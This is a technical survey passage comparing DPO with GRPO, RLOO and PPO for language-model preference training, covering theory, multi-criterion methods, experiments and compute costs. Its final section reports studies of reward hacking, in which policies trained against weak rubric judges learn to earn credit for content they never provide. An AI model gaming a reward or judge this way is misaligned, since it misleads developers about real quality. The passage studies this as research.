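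*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for *online DPO*, which collects new labelled pairs during training. If the pairs are sampled suitably, the online DPO objective approximates the KL-penalised reward. The approximation error can become large when rewards cover a wide range or the policy fits them poorly.

The match also depends on how the labels are chosen. If a judge scores both responses and always labels the higher-scoring one as better, the bracket becomes $1 - \Lambda(\Delta_{ij})$, which no longer contains the reward gap and is never zero.

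### How far the equivalence goes

The subtitle of *It Takes Two*, by Wu and colleagues, is "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO". Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, give a precise version of the claim. If a group contains $m$ correct and $n$ incorrect responses, the GRPO gradient is

$$\hat g_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{\sqrt{mn}}{G}\ \underset{y^+,\,y^-}{\text{average}}\big[s(y^+) - s(y^-)\big]$$

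where the average covers every pair of one correct and one incorrect response. With two correct responses in a group of eight, the factor in front is 0.43. The result requires a pass-or-fail reward, a group with at least one response of each kind, no clipping, and updates that treat the response as a whole without dividing by its length.

Truong and colleagues show that the DPO and GRPO gradients are both sums of the same pairwise directions with positive weights. GRPO weights every correct–incorrect pair in a group equally, while DPO's weights depend on the margins, so the two sums can be very different. The theorem is therefore weaker than their conclusion that DPO "preserves the same optimization direction as GRPO". Suppose two pairs have directions (1, 0) and (−2, 1). With equal weights they add up to (−1, 1), but if the first pair counts four times as much, the sum is (2, 1), which is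 more than 90 degrees away.

For a single prompt, the DPO and GRPO gradients are certain to point in the same direction in two cases. The first is when a group has two responses and only one is correct, so there is only one pair to compare. Wu and colleagues studied this case. The second is at the first step of training, when every margin is zero, provided that DPO uses all the correct–incorrect pairs from the same group. Even in these cases, the two methods may weight prompts differently. After the first step, standard DPO keeps using its old pairs while GRPO samples new responses.

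Clipping is another difference between GRPO and DPO. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) rewrites the clipped GRPO objective as a contrast between the probability ratios of correct and incorrect responses. Once a correct response passes its clipping limit, it drops out of the gradient, but the update can still lower the probability of the incorrect responses paired with it. DPO always gives both responses in a pair the same weight.

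### A counterexample with graded rewards

When rewards are graded, GRPO's treatment of a pair of responses also depends on the other responses in the group. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) shows this with two responses whose rewards are 1.0 and 0.6.

| Group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of *a* | Advantage of *b* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
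| 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, −0.2 | 0.425 | about 0.45 | about 1.28 | about 0.39 | about 0.89 |

Without rounding the standard deviation, the last difference is 0.91. Adding two worse responses more than halves the advantage gap between *a* and *b* and changes *b*'s advantage from negative to positive. In DPO, the margin for this pair depends only on the probabilities of *a* and *b* under the policy and the reference model.

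Gaikwad generalised this example into a test. A method reduces to a standard form if its margins come from a single score per response, its weights depend only on the prompt, and any further transformation preserves or uniformly reverses the order of the margins. Of 33 methods, 25 pass, and ten share DPO's form, including four that their inventors derived from game theory. Methods with the same form rank responses the same way, but their gradients can differ in size, so they may behave differently in training.

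The example doesn't apply equally to GRPO and RLOO, although both fail the test, supposedly for the same reason. The difference between two RLOO advantages is $\frac{G}{G-1}(r_i - r_j)$, which changes with the group size (from 0.8 to 0.53 in the example) but not with the other responses' rewards. If the group size is fixed, only GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the gap between *a* and *b* depend on the rest of the group.

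The counterexample is compatible with the theorem on pass-or-fail rewards because it shows that the pairs' weights differ, while the theorem covers their directions.

### What a label leaves out

A single label keeps even less of the information in the scores when there are several criteria. For example, three answers to the warfarin question might be scored with weights of 0.5 for correctness, 0.3 for completeness and 0.2 for brevity.

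| Answer | Correct | Complete | Brief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full advice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B: curt refusal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| C: "Yes, a normal dose is fine" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

A judge that compares total rewards prefers A to both B and C. A's total is 0.1 higher than B's and 0.6 higher than C's, and the larger gap separates safe advice from dangerous advice. RLOO weights the pair A and C six times as heavily as the pair A and B, while DPO initially weights both the same. The preference label also omits the reason A won. A is more complete than B but less brief, and the update makes its length more probable along with its content. A summed reward does not show the reason either, but a developer who keeps the separate scores can still use them, as GDPO and CoCA do.

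Repeated labels can recover the size of the gap if labellers disagree in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes. On this scale, they would prefer A to B 52.5% of the time and A to C 64.6% of the time. Distinguishing 52.5% from an even split would take about 1,600 labels, even at a lenient standard of two standard errors.

A developer can instead label each pair separately on every criterion. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) points out that the labels for one pair may then conflict, and that a developer can measure how often this happens before training. A and B tie on correctness, but A wins on completeness and B wins on brevity. In a small example, Agnihotri ran DPO on one criterion's labels alone, on only the pairs where the criteria agreed, and on labels from a single combined score. All three missed large parts of the Pareto front.

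The simplest way to use all the labels is to add up one DPO loss per criterion, each multiplied by its weight. This averages the criteria's label probabilities, which isn't the same as adding their rewards. Suppose one response is better by 5 on safety, with a weight of 0.4, and worse by 2 on helpfulness, with a weight of 0.6. Its weighted total is 0.8 higher. But the average probability of a label in its favour is

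$$0.4 \times 99.3\% + 0.6 \times 11.9\% = 46.9\%$$

so minimising the weighted loss shifts the policy towards the other response. Once a safety gap is large enough to make the label nearly certain, making it larger has almost no effect.

### Multi-objective DPO

Multi-objective DPO (MODPO), which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, introduced, adds rewards instead. It takes labelled pairs for one criterion, $k$, and trains a reward model $\hat r_j$ for each of the others. The weighted total gap between two responses is $w_k$ times their gap on criterion $k$, plus the contribution of the other criteria:

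$$m = \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\,\big(\hat r_j(x,y^+) - \hat r_j(x,y^-)\big)$$

The policy's implicit margin should equal this total, so the gap it implies on criterion $k$ alone is $(\Delta_\theta - m)/w_k$. MODPO fits that quantity to the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \Lambda\!\left(\frac{\Delta_\theta - m}{w_k}\right)\right]$$

Suppose helpfulness and safety each have a weight of 0.5, and the labels are for helpfulness. The pair's initial weight in the update is $1.76\beta$ if the more helpful response is also safer by 2 points, but $0.24\beta$ if it is less safe by 2 points. The update therefore depends on the size of the safety difference, which a safety label alone would not provide.

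Zhou and colleagues prove that this loss has the same ideal solution as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. The proof assumes, as DPO does, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and also that the reward models are accurate. The weight on a pair is always positive, so if each pair has one label, every update favours the more helpful response, however unsafe it is. Only contrary labels on the same or similar pairs can counteract this.

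MODPO also uses reward models, which DPO had removed. The developer can train them once and reuse them for every set of weights, but each set needs its own policy, as *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes. Zhou and colleagues tested the method with at most three criteria, far fewer than a typical rubric contains.

### Reconciling conflicting gradients

A 2026 successor does without reward models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, propose RACO, which computes a separate DPO gradient $g_k$ for each criterion's labels. The weighted sum $g_0 = \sum_k w_k g_k$ can improve one criterion while harming another, so RACO corrects it in three steps:

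1. It finds the mixture of the gradients, with proportions $p_k$, that best protects the criterion the update would help least.
2. It reduces any $p_k$ that exceeds the developer's weight $w_k$ to that weight.
3. It rescales the resulting mixture to a fixed fraction of the length of $g_0$ and adds it to $g_0$.

Without the second step, the correction can favour a criterion that the developer considers minor. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the mixture is 0.3 and 0.7, the limit reduces the mixture to 0.3 and 0.2, so the second criterion's share falls from 70% to 40%. But if the mixture consists entirely of the second criterion, the limit has no effect, because the third step restores the correction to its full length.

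Chen and colleagues prove that RACO converges to points where no small change improves every criterion's loss at once. The gradient of the weighted loss is zero at these points, and any point where it is zero has the same property, so plain loss weighting offers the same guarantee. The correction can change the path training takes and which of several solutions it reaches. RACO retains which response won on each criterion, but unlike MODPO it doesn't recover by how much.

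*Which Preferences to Train On?* describes SIPO, another approach that tries to remove the conflict from the data. It trains one policy per criterion and combines them to generate new responses. It keeps those that score higher than both original responses on every criterion, as measured by the policies' implicit rewards, and trains on the resulting pairs.

### When RLHF and DPO reach different policies

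RLHF and DPO have the same ideal solution, but a real model may not be able to represent it. Shi and colleagues analyse this case, first assuming unlimited labels and perfect optimisation. They judge a policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy model represent the best policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the best policy |
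| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can be better |

In the second row, RLHF learns the correct reward and then finds the best policy the model can represent. DPO finds the policy whose margins best predict the labels, which may not be the one with the highest reward. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO, which collects new pairs during training, does no better than offline DPO. In the third row, RLHF optimises a faulty reward, while DPO doesn't use a reward model.

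When neither the reward model nor the policy is adequate, the result depends on whether RLHF or DPO learns the better reward, treating DPO's implicit margins as its reward. If the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same reward gaps, RLHF and DPO do equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

The second row is probably more common than the third for models of similar size, because the policy's task is harder. A reward model only scores finished responses, whereas a policy chooses one token at a time, so the right probability for an early token depends on how the reference model would continue the response and what reward those continuations would earn.

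The theory applies less directly when a program or a rubric judge supplies the scores, because there may be no reward model to train. If the scores are what the developer wants, the first two rows apply, and the policy-gradient method should do at least as well as DPO. If a judge's scores are faulty and DPO's labels come from the same judge, DPO gains nothing from avoiding a reward model. Both conclusions assume the policy-gradient method maximises the KL-penalised reward exactly, but GRPO changes that objective by dividing by the standard deviation.

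With limited data, DPO can also need more labels because the policy's task is harder. Shi and colleagues analyse two-token responses where the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ labelled pairs, the reward model's error scales as $k \log d / n$ and DPO's as $d/n$. If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, DPO's error is about 14 times as large, ignoring constants. Reward learning can leave out the irrelevant features, but DPO mixes the reference model's probabilities with the reward, so all the features may matter.

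The faster rate requires a search over sets of features, which is impractical when there are many features. For a practical estimator, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error shrinks like $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. Their proof that DPO can't do better than $d/n$ applies only when $n$ is at least roughly $d^2$, or a million pairs in this example. At that size, the practical estimator's guaranteed error is about eight times DPO's. The theorem therefore doesn't establish an advantage for RLHF with the practical estimator. In the paper's small tests with GPT-2, however, reward models learned better than DPO from a few thousand pairs.

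## Experiments comparing the two families

In theory, DPO and the policy-gradient methods can share an ideal solution, but in practice one may come closer to it than the other. Many experiments compare offline DPO with on-policy GRPO or PPO, so they change both whether the responses come from the current policy and whether the loss uses advantages or labelled pairs. If GRPO performs better in such a comparison, the developer can't tell whether to switch algorithms or just collect new pairs more often.

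### Separating the data from the loss

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately, using Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One copy of the model generated responses, a second learned from them, and the first received the second's weights after every $s$ updates. DPO is fully online when $s = 1$, offline when the weights are never copied, and what Lanchantin and colleagues call semi-online in between. They ran GRPO only with $s = 1$, and their version subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation or the response length, so it is close to RLOO.

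The experiments covered two training tasks. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each DPO pair consisted of a random correct response and a random incorrect one. For general requests, a reward model scored the responses. DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a pair, while GRPO used the scores directly.

The table shows accuracy on the first three benchmarks, which test mathematics, and results against a reference model on the last two, which test general requests. GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval, with a correction for length, and GPT-4o judged ArenaHard.

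| Benchmark | Untrained | Offline DPO | Online DPO | GRPO | Gain from fresh data | Gain from switching to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 47.4 | 53.7 | 58.7 | 58.1 | +5.0 | −0.6 |
| NuminaMath | 33.9 | 36.4 | 39.6 | 38.8 | +3.2 | −0.8 |
| AMC23 | 23.7 | 28.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| AlpacaEval | 27.3 | 53.2 | 83.1 | 75.2 | +29.9 | −7.9 |
| ArenaHard | 27.8 | 38.2 | 50.4 | 54.3 | +12.2 | +3.9 |

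Fresh data accounted for most of GRPO's lead over offline DPO. On mathematics, the differences between online DPO and GRPO were within the noise. On general requests they were larger, but online DPO scored higher on one benchmark and GRPO on the other, so neither loss function was clearly better.

On math, DPO didn't need completely fresh data. Semi-online DPO with 100 updates between copies of the weights to the generator scored 58.9 on Math500, as high as fully online DPO. Training on general requests needed more frequent copying. An interval of 100 updates made training too unstable, and an interval of 10 scored 81.6 on AlpacaEval but only 43.0 on ArenaHard, 7.4 points below fully online DPO. An interval of 5 scored 49.8 on ArenaHard, 0.6 points below fully online DPO.

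Two details of the set-up may exaggerate the benefit of fresh data. In the mathematics runs, online DPO also updated its reference model during training, while offline DPO kept the original one. The runs on general requests all kept a fixed reference model, but they repeated only 1,000 prompts up to 48 times (1,500 updates of 32 prompts each). Offline DPO saw the same responses on every pass, while the online methods generated new ones. Choosing the best checkpoint from each run limits the harm from this repetition but doesn't give offline DPO more data.

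Lanchantin and colleagues also tested whether using only one pair per prompt hurts DPO's performance. They averaged the DPO loss over every combination of a correct and an incorrect response, which uses the same pairs as GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward. Performance barely changed, and adding the GRPO loss made no substantial difference either. This is further evidence that the choice of loss matters little on mathematics when the data is fresh.

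### Comparisons that change both

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compared DPO, PPO and GRPO on about 7,500 user requests with the same reward model. Its main models write out a plan before answering. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks of conversation, creative writing, instruction following and knowledge. The first four models had first learned to imitate responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the last two had not.

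| Starting model | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2 | 36.3 | 39.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 37.4 | 39.3 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 37.8 | 43.0 | 48.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.1 | 37.9 | 42.2 | 43.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no imitation | 1.4 | 4.3 | 25.6 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no imitation | 10.6 | 22.9 | 10.0 | 36.4 |

GRPO beat DPO by 2.8 to 6.0 points on the first four models. The gap was similar, at 5.0 to 6.0 points, for versions trained to answer without a plan.

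The paper calls its DPO "on-policy", but the preference pairs came from the initial model, before DPO training began. Lanchantin and colleagues would call this offline DPO, so stale data could explain the whole gap. The amount of data can't, because DPO drew on 60,480 responses (eight for each of 7,560 prompts) and GRPO generated 61,440 over its 120 updates.

The results without imitation also fit this explanation. The original Llama model answered so badly that even the better response in a pair was probably poor, and DPO barely improved the model. GRPO could learn from better responses once the policy started producing them. Sampling from the current policy did not always help, though, since PPO did not improve the original Qwen model.

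An older comparison by Ahmadian and colleagues also changed both the data and the loss. DPO learned directly from a fixed set of human preferences. The other methods generated new responses and scored them with a reward model trained on the same kind of preferences. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose each trained model's output over a reference text.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
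|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RAFT, four responses | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

RLOO beat DPO in all three settings, by 2.2 to 11.3 points. A preference for longer answers can't explain its lead on dialogue with Llama, where DPO's responses averaged 104 tokens and RLOO's 61. RAFT, which imitates the best of several new responses and uses neither an advantage nor a pairwise loss, also beat DPO in all three settings, which again suggests that the difference comes from the data.

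However, DPO beat both PPO and REINFORCE on dialogue. With Llama, PPO's responses averaged only 17 tokens, which suggests that training went wrong. An on-policy method can evidently lose to offline DPO when it works poorly, so these results don't support a general ranking of the two families.

### Choosing pairs with a checklist

In all these experiments, each response had a single score. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues instead used separate criterion scores to choose pairs of responses for DPO in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025). They call the method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, though it trains offline and never estimates an advantage.

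They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. For each one, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model read several responses of varying quality and wrote a checklist of the ways a response could fail, with an importance weight from 0 to 100 for each item. The method then built the training pairs in four steps:

1. The 7-billion-parameter policy generated two responses to each instruction.
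2. The larger model scored each response from 0 to 100 on every item, 25 times, and the method averaged the scores. Where a program could check an item, such as whether a word appears, the method averaged the program's verdict with the judge's score.
3. The method kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any single item.
4. In each remaining pair, the response with the higher weighted average became the preferred one.

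The table compares this with two other ways of choosing pairs, both also followed by DPO. The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two test how it responds to general requests.

| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
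| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The checklist was the only source of labels that improved all five scores. The comparison with the same judge is the most informative, because both versions averaged 25 scores from the same model. The programs explain only part of the difference, since the checklist version still scored 73.8 on FollowBench without them. The reward model did better on general requests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. That benchmark may reward qualities that are missing from a checklist drawn from the instruction.

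The third step requires separate scores for each criterion, but it can select pairs whose labels are least informative. In the warfarin example, the full advice and the curt refusal differ by the full range on completeness and on brevity, in opposite directions, and their weighted totals differ by only 0.1. The filter would rank this pair above one in which the better response leads by half the range on every criterion, which gives a total gap of 0.5. DPO initially gives both pairs the same weight. A developer could instead filter by the gap in the weighted total, though Viswanathan and colleagues don't report testing this.

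The checklist study left policy-gradient training on its scores to future work. *Rubrics as Rewards* trained with GRPO on similar scores, but with different prompts, judges and benchmarks.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested the published checklist model alongside their own GRPO model, which started from the same Qwen model. Across three conversation benchmarks and one creative-writing benchmark, the checklist model averaged 32.1 and the GRPO model 48.3. But the two differ in almost everything except their starting model, including the reward, the imitation of Gemini and the written plan. Replacing GRPO with offline DPO in Bhaskar and colleagues' own recipe lowered the average to 38.6, which removed about 10 of the 16 points between the two models. Most of the remaining difference comes from creative writing, where imitating Gemini had already produced a large gain.

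### The missing comparison with several criteria

In March 2025, Li, Li and colleagues published *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, which appears from its abstract to offer a direct comparison. They trained Qwen models with GRPO on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A small reward model scored politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety from 0 to 1, and the four scores had equal weight.

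| Model size | Politeness | Meaningfulness | Actionability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.53 → 0.66 | 0.42 → 0.70 |
| 7B | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.62 → 0.82 |
| 14B | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.67 → 0.85 |

All four scores rose at every model size, and safety rose most. The same reward model supplied both the training reward and these scores, so the increases are weak evidence that the answers improved. A small blind test provides stronger evidence. Human annotators preferred the trained 7-billion-parameter model's response in 72% of cases and the original model's in 10%.

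The abstract also describes a comparison with PPO and DPO, but the paper contains no such experiment. Li and colleagues write that a full comparison was beyond their resources, and they speculate about how the other methods would have done. The study therefore shows that GRPO can raise scores on four criteria together, but it doesn't show that GRPO does this better than DPO.

The paper also compares its reward model with one that predicts only the combined score. With the single score, the smallest model became slightly safer but less meaningful, which the paper attributes to the loss of separate criteria. But the paper's method adds the four predictions together before passing them to GRPO, so both versions optimize the same total. The difference must come from errors in the reward models or from chance.

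*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test. It uses the same scores for GRPO and DPO, but only one score per response. A language model turns requests such as "make it warmer" into two numbers that control a loudspeaker's sound. The researchers used about 90,000 user choices to estimate how likely people were to accept each setting. GRPO used these estimates as rewards, and DPO used them to rank pairs of settings.

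With a weak KL penalty, offline DPO often lost the required output format, while GRPO produced valid output every time even with no penalty. Stylianou and colleagues attribute DPO's failures to new kinds of malformed output that a fixed set of pairs can't penalise. This is the same weakness as in the earlier aspirin example, and fresh pairs should help DPO here too.

Training with GRPO and then DPO gave the best results, but the DPO stage had extra information. When the GRPO model failed to find the settings that users liked most, the researchers found them by searching the estimates directly and added them as preferred responses. The result therefore doesn't show that DPO's loss improves on GRPO's when both have the same information.

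None of these studies trains both families on the same separate criterion scores. A clean test would sample one group of responses per prompt, score each response once on every criterion, and train one policy on the advantages and another on pairs chosen by the same weighted total. Both policies would need fresh responses at the same rate. A third policy, trained with a method such as MODPO that keeps the size of the gaps between scores, could show how much information preference labels discard. Until someone runs this test, the best guess comes from the single-score experiments, where the choice of loss mattered less than the age of the data.

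### Sampling, judging and memory

The table compares what each method needs during training, assuming a KL penalty and, for the methods that score new responses, a reward model or judge.

| Method | Responses during training | Models needed during training |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | None | Policy, reference |
| Online DPO | New ones for each prompt, of which it uses two | Policy, reference, judge |
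| RLOO or GRPO | New ones for each prompt, all of which it uses | Policy, reference, judge |
| PPO | At least one new one for each prompt | Policy, reference, judge, value model |

Because DPO learns from only two responses per prompt, its update needs less GPU memory than one that processes a whole group. It doesn't always need less sampling, though. Bhaskar and colleagues generated almost as many responses for DPO as for GRPO, and when the reward is pass or fail, online DPO has to sample until it has both a correct and an incorrect response. GRPO can also reduce memory use and sampling by using smaller groups. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, GRPO scored 55.7 on Math500 with four responses per prompt, 58.1 with eight and 57.6 with twelve.

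With several criteria, judging can take far more compute than training. Viswanathan and colleagues took about 92 hours to score their pairs on eight H100 GPUs and about three hours to train the policy on the same hardware. Collecting five scores per item instead of 25 cut the judging to 40 hours. Results on two of the instruction-following benchmarks stayed about the same, but those on FollowBench became less consistent.

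Using GRPO with 16 responses per prompt instead of two would have made the same judging procedure take roughly eight times as long, or about a month. On-policy training with rubrics therefore depends on a faster judge, fewer prompts or fewer scores per item. Online DPO has the same problem, because the judge must score every response before the algorithm can choose a pair. But developers can reuse an offline dataset for many training runs, and if they change the criteria's weights, they can recalculate the labels from stored scores without calling the judge again.

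Semi-online training falls between the two. It needs as many new responses and verdicts as online training, but the machines can produce those for the next $s$ updates in parallel, without waiting for new weights after each one. This could save a lot of time with large models or slow judges.

### Stability

Neither family trains reliably without tuning. Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO runs often diverged suddenly. This happened less often when they increased a small constant in the Adam optimiser that prevents very small gradients from producing full-sized updates. On mathematics, online DPO with a fixed reference model could also collapse into producing very short responses, and accuracy also fell. Updating the reference model along with the copy of the model that generates responses prevented this.

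Dividing by response length made GRPO training less stable, so the researchers omitted this step. On mathematics, both GRPO and online DPO sharply reduced the variety of the policy's next-token choices, and adding a bonus for variety didn't reliably prevent this. Offline DPO showed no such drop, but the researchers measured variety on its old training responses, which could hide a change in the current policy.

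With online DPO, training on mathematics and general requests together, each with its own reward, raised Math500 from 47.4 to 57.3 and ArenaHard from 27.8 to 57.1. Training only on general requests lowered Math500 to 35.0. The order mattered when the researchers trained on one task after the other. Starting with mathematics gave a final Math500 score of 33.3, while starting with general requests gave 54.7 and kept the gains on general requests. The experiment applied different criteria to different prompts, so it doesn't test conflicts between criteria within one response.

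### Offline training for research agents

The case for offline training is strongest when each response requires slow or expensive actions. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer difficult questions by searching the web. In a trial with GRPO, 50 updates cost about $350 in search fees, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes. Sampling many attempts at once also sent bursts of requests to outside services, which could fail or reject them.

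The researchers used no online training for their final model. They first trained it to imitate 33,000 successful attempts by stronger models. The model then generated several attempts per task, and a language model scored them on criteria such as logical consistency and factual correctness. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave about 21,000 pairs for DPO. The table compares the final model with WebExplorer, a model of the same size trained partly online.

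| Benchmark | OffSeeker, imitation only | OffSeeker, with DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| HLE | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each model led on three benchmarks, so offline training can produce a competitive agent. DPO improved every score, but only by 1.0 to 3.9 points, and most of the performance came from imitation. The two models also learned from different data, so the table can't show what GRPO would have added to OffSeeker.

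Other results collected in *OffSeeker* suggest that online training could improve scores a lot or hardly at all. It raised the four reported scores of WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, by 6.7 to 15.8 points. For DeepDive, which has 9 billion parameters, it changed three scores by between −0.6 and 3.0 points.

Zhou and colleagues put the search cost of their offline training at zero, but this leaves out the searches needed to collect the data. They assume 15 searches per task and a price of $1 per 1,000 searches. At that rate, the 33,000 attempts used for imitation would have cost about $500, more than the GRPO trial, and the discarded attempts and the DPO data would add to this. Full-scale online training costs more, with estimates of over $2,900 for WebExplorer and $4,300 for DeepDive. Offline training saves more when other researchers reuse the published data, since they can train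 a model without paying for searches.

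## When criterion scores rise and quality does not

Every method described so far, online or offline, improves whatever the scores reward. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without making the improvement it was meant to measure, as when the model trained with GRPO raised its readability score by not writing in Japanese. With rubrics, this can happen because the judge makes mistakes or the rubric is incomplete.

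Suppose a rubric for the warfarin question requires the answer to name the signs of bleeding that call for a doctor. A judge might accept "watch for anything unusual", which names none. A better judge would catch this. But another answer might name the signs correctly and then add ten more statements about warfarin, two of them false. If no rubric item covers false statements, even a perfect judge will give this answer full marks.

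### Tracking a judge's mistakes during training

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the two problems separately. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, and kept all other settings the same.

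A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the reference. On the untrained model's responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both domains. Most of the weak judge's errors were passing criteria that the panel failed. The panel did not influence training. It graded the policy's responses with the same rubrics and weights as the training judge, so any gap between their rewards comes from different verdicts.

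Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts. For criterion $k$ of prompt $i$, let $N_{ik}$ be 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint. Let $J_{ik}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. The *exploitation rate* is

$$\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}\, J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}}$$

If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A credit counts as a mistake only if every panel member rejects it, so Mahmoud and colleagues treat the rate as a lower bound.

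With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points in medical runs that paired the weak judge with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a larger policy didn't prevent the increase.

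The rate covers only new credits, so a rate of 65% doesn't mean that most of the total reward was false. Some of the rise in the rate may come from slower learning, because verdicts that flip by chance make up more of the new credits once real improvements become rare. But the panel's own reward also stopped improving. In the medical run with the weak judge, it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and had slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising.

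HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, gave a similar picture for the medical runs:

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The policy trained against the weak judge reached its highest score at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper gives the loss as 25%, but its figures work out to 19%.) The policy still finished well above the untrained model.

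### Credit for content that isn't there

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge inferred something that the response never stated. In the other 29%, the response was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the three causes made up nearly the same proportions for both.

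Fan and Yoon (*MetaRubric*, 2026) tested whether the judge's credit for a criterion depends on the content the criterion requires. They took 1,000 responses from training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied a particular criterion, leaving general remarks in place. As a control, they had it delete general remarks and leave the required content. The table shows how often the judge still credited the criterion after each edit.

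| Judge | Required content deleted | General remarks deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

GPT-4o-mini withdrew only 11 percentage points more of its credits when the required content was deleted than when general remarks were deleted. The newer judge was more sensitive, but it still credited most of the missing content. GPT-5.5 may not have removed all the relevant text, so the true rates of crediting missing content may be somewhat lower.

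Giving an answer credit it didn't earn can reverse the direction of its update. Suppose four answers to the warfarin question have rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.7. The first answer's advantage is 0.1. If 0.3 of its reward was for warning signs it never named, its correct reward is 0.5 and the group mean falls to 0.625. Its advantage should have been −0.125, so training makes the answer more likely when it should make it less likely.

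### Which mistakes a policy learns to exploit

A judge's overall error rate is a poor guide to how much harm its errors will do. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and found that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger can halt progress or ruin the policy, sometimes even when they are rare at first.

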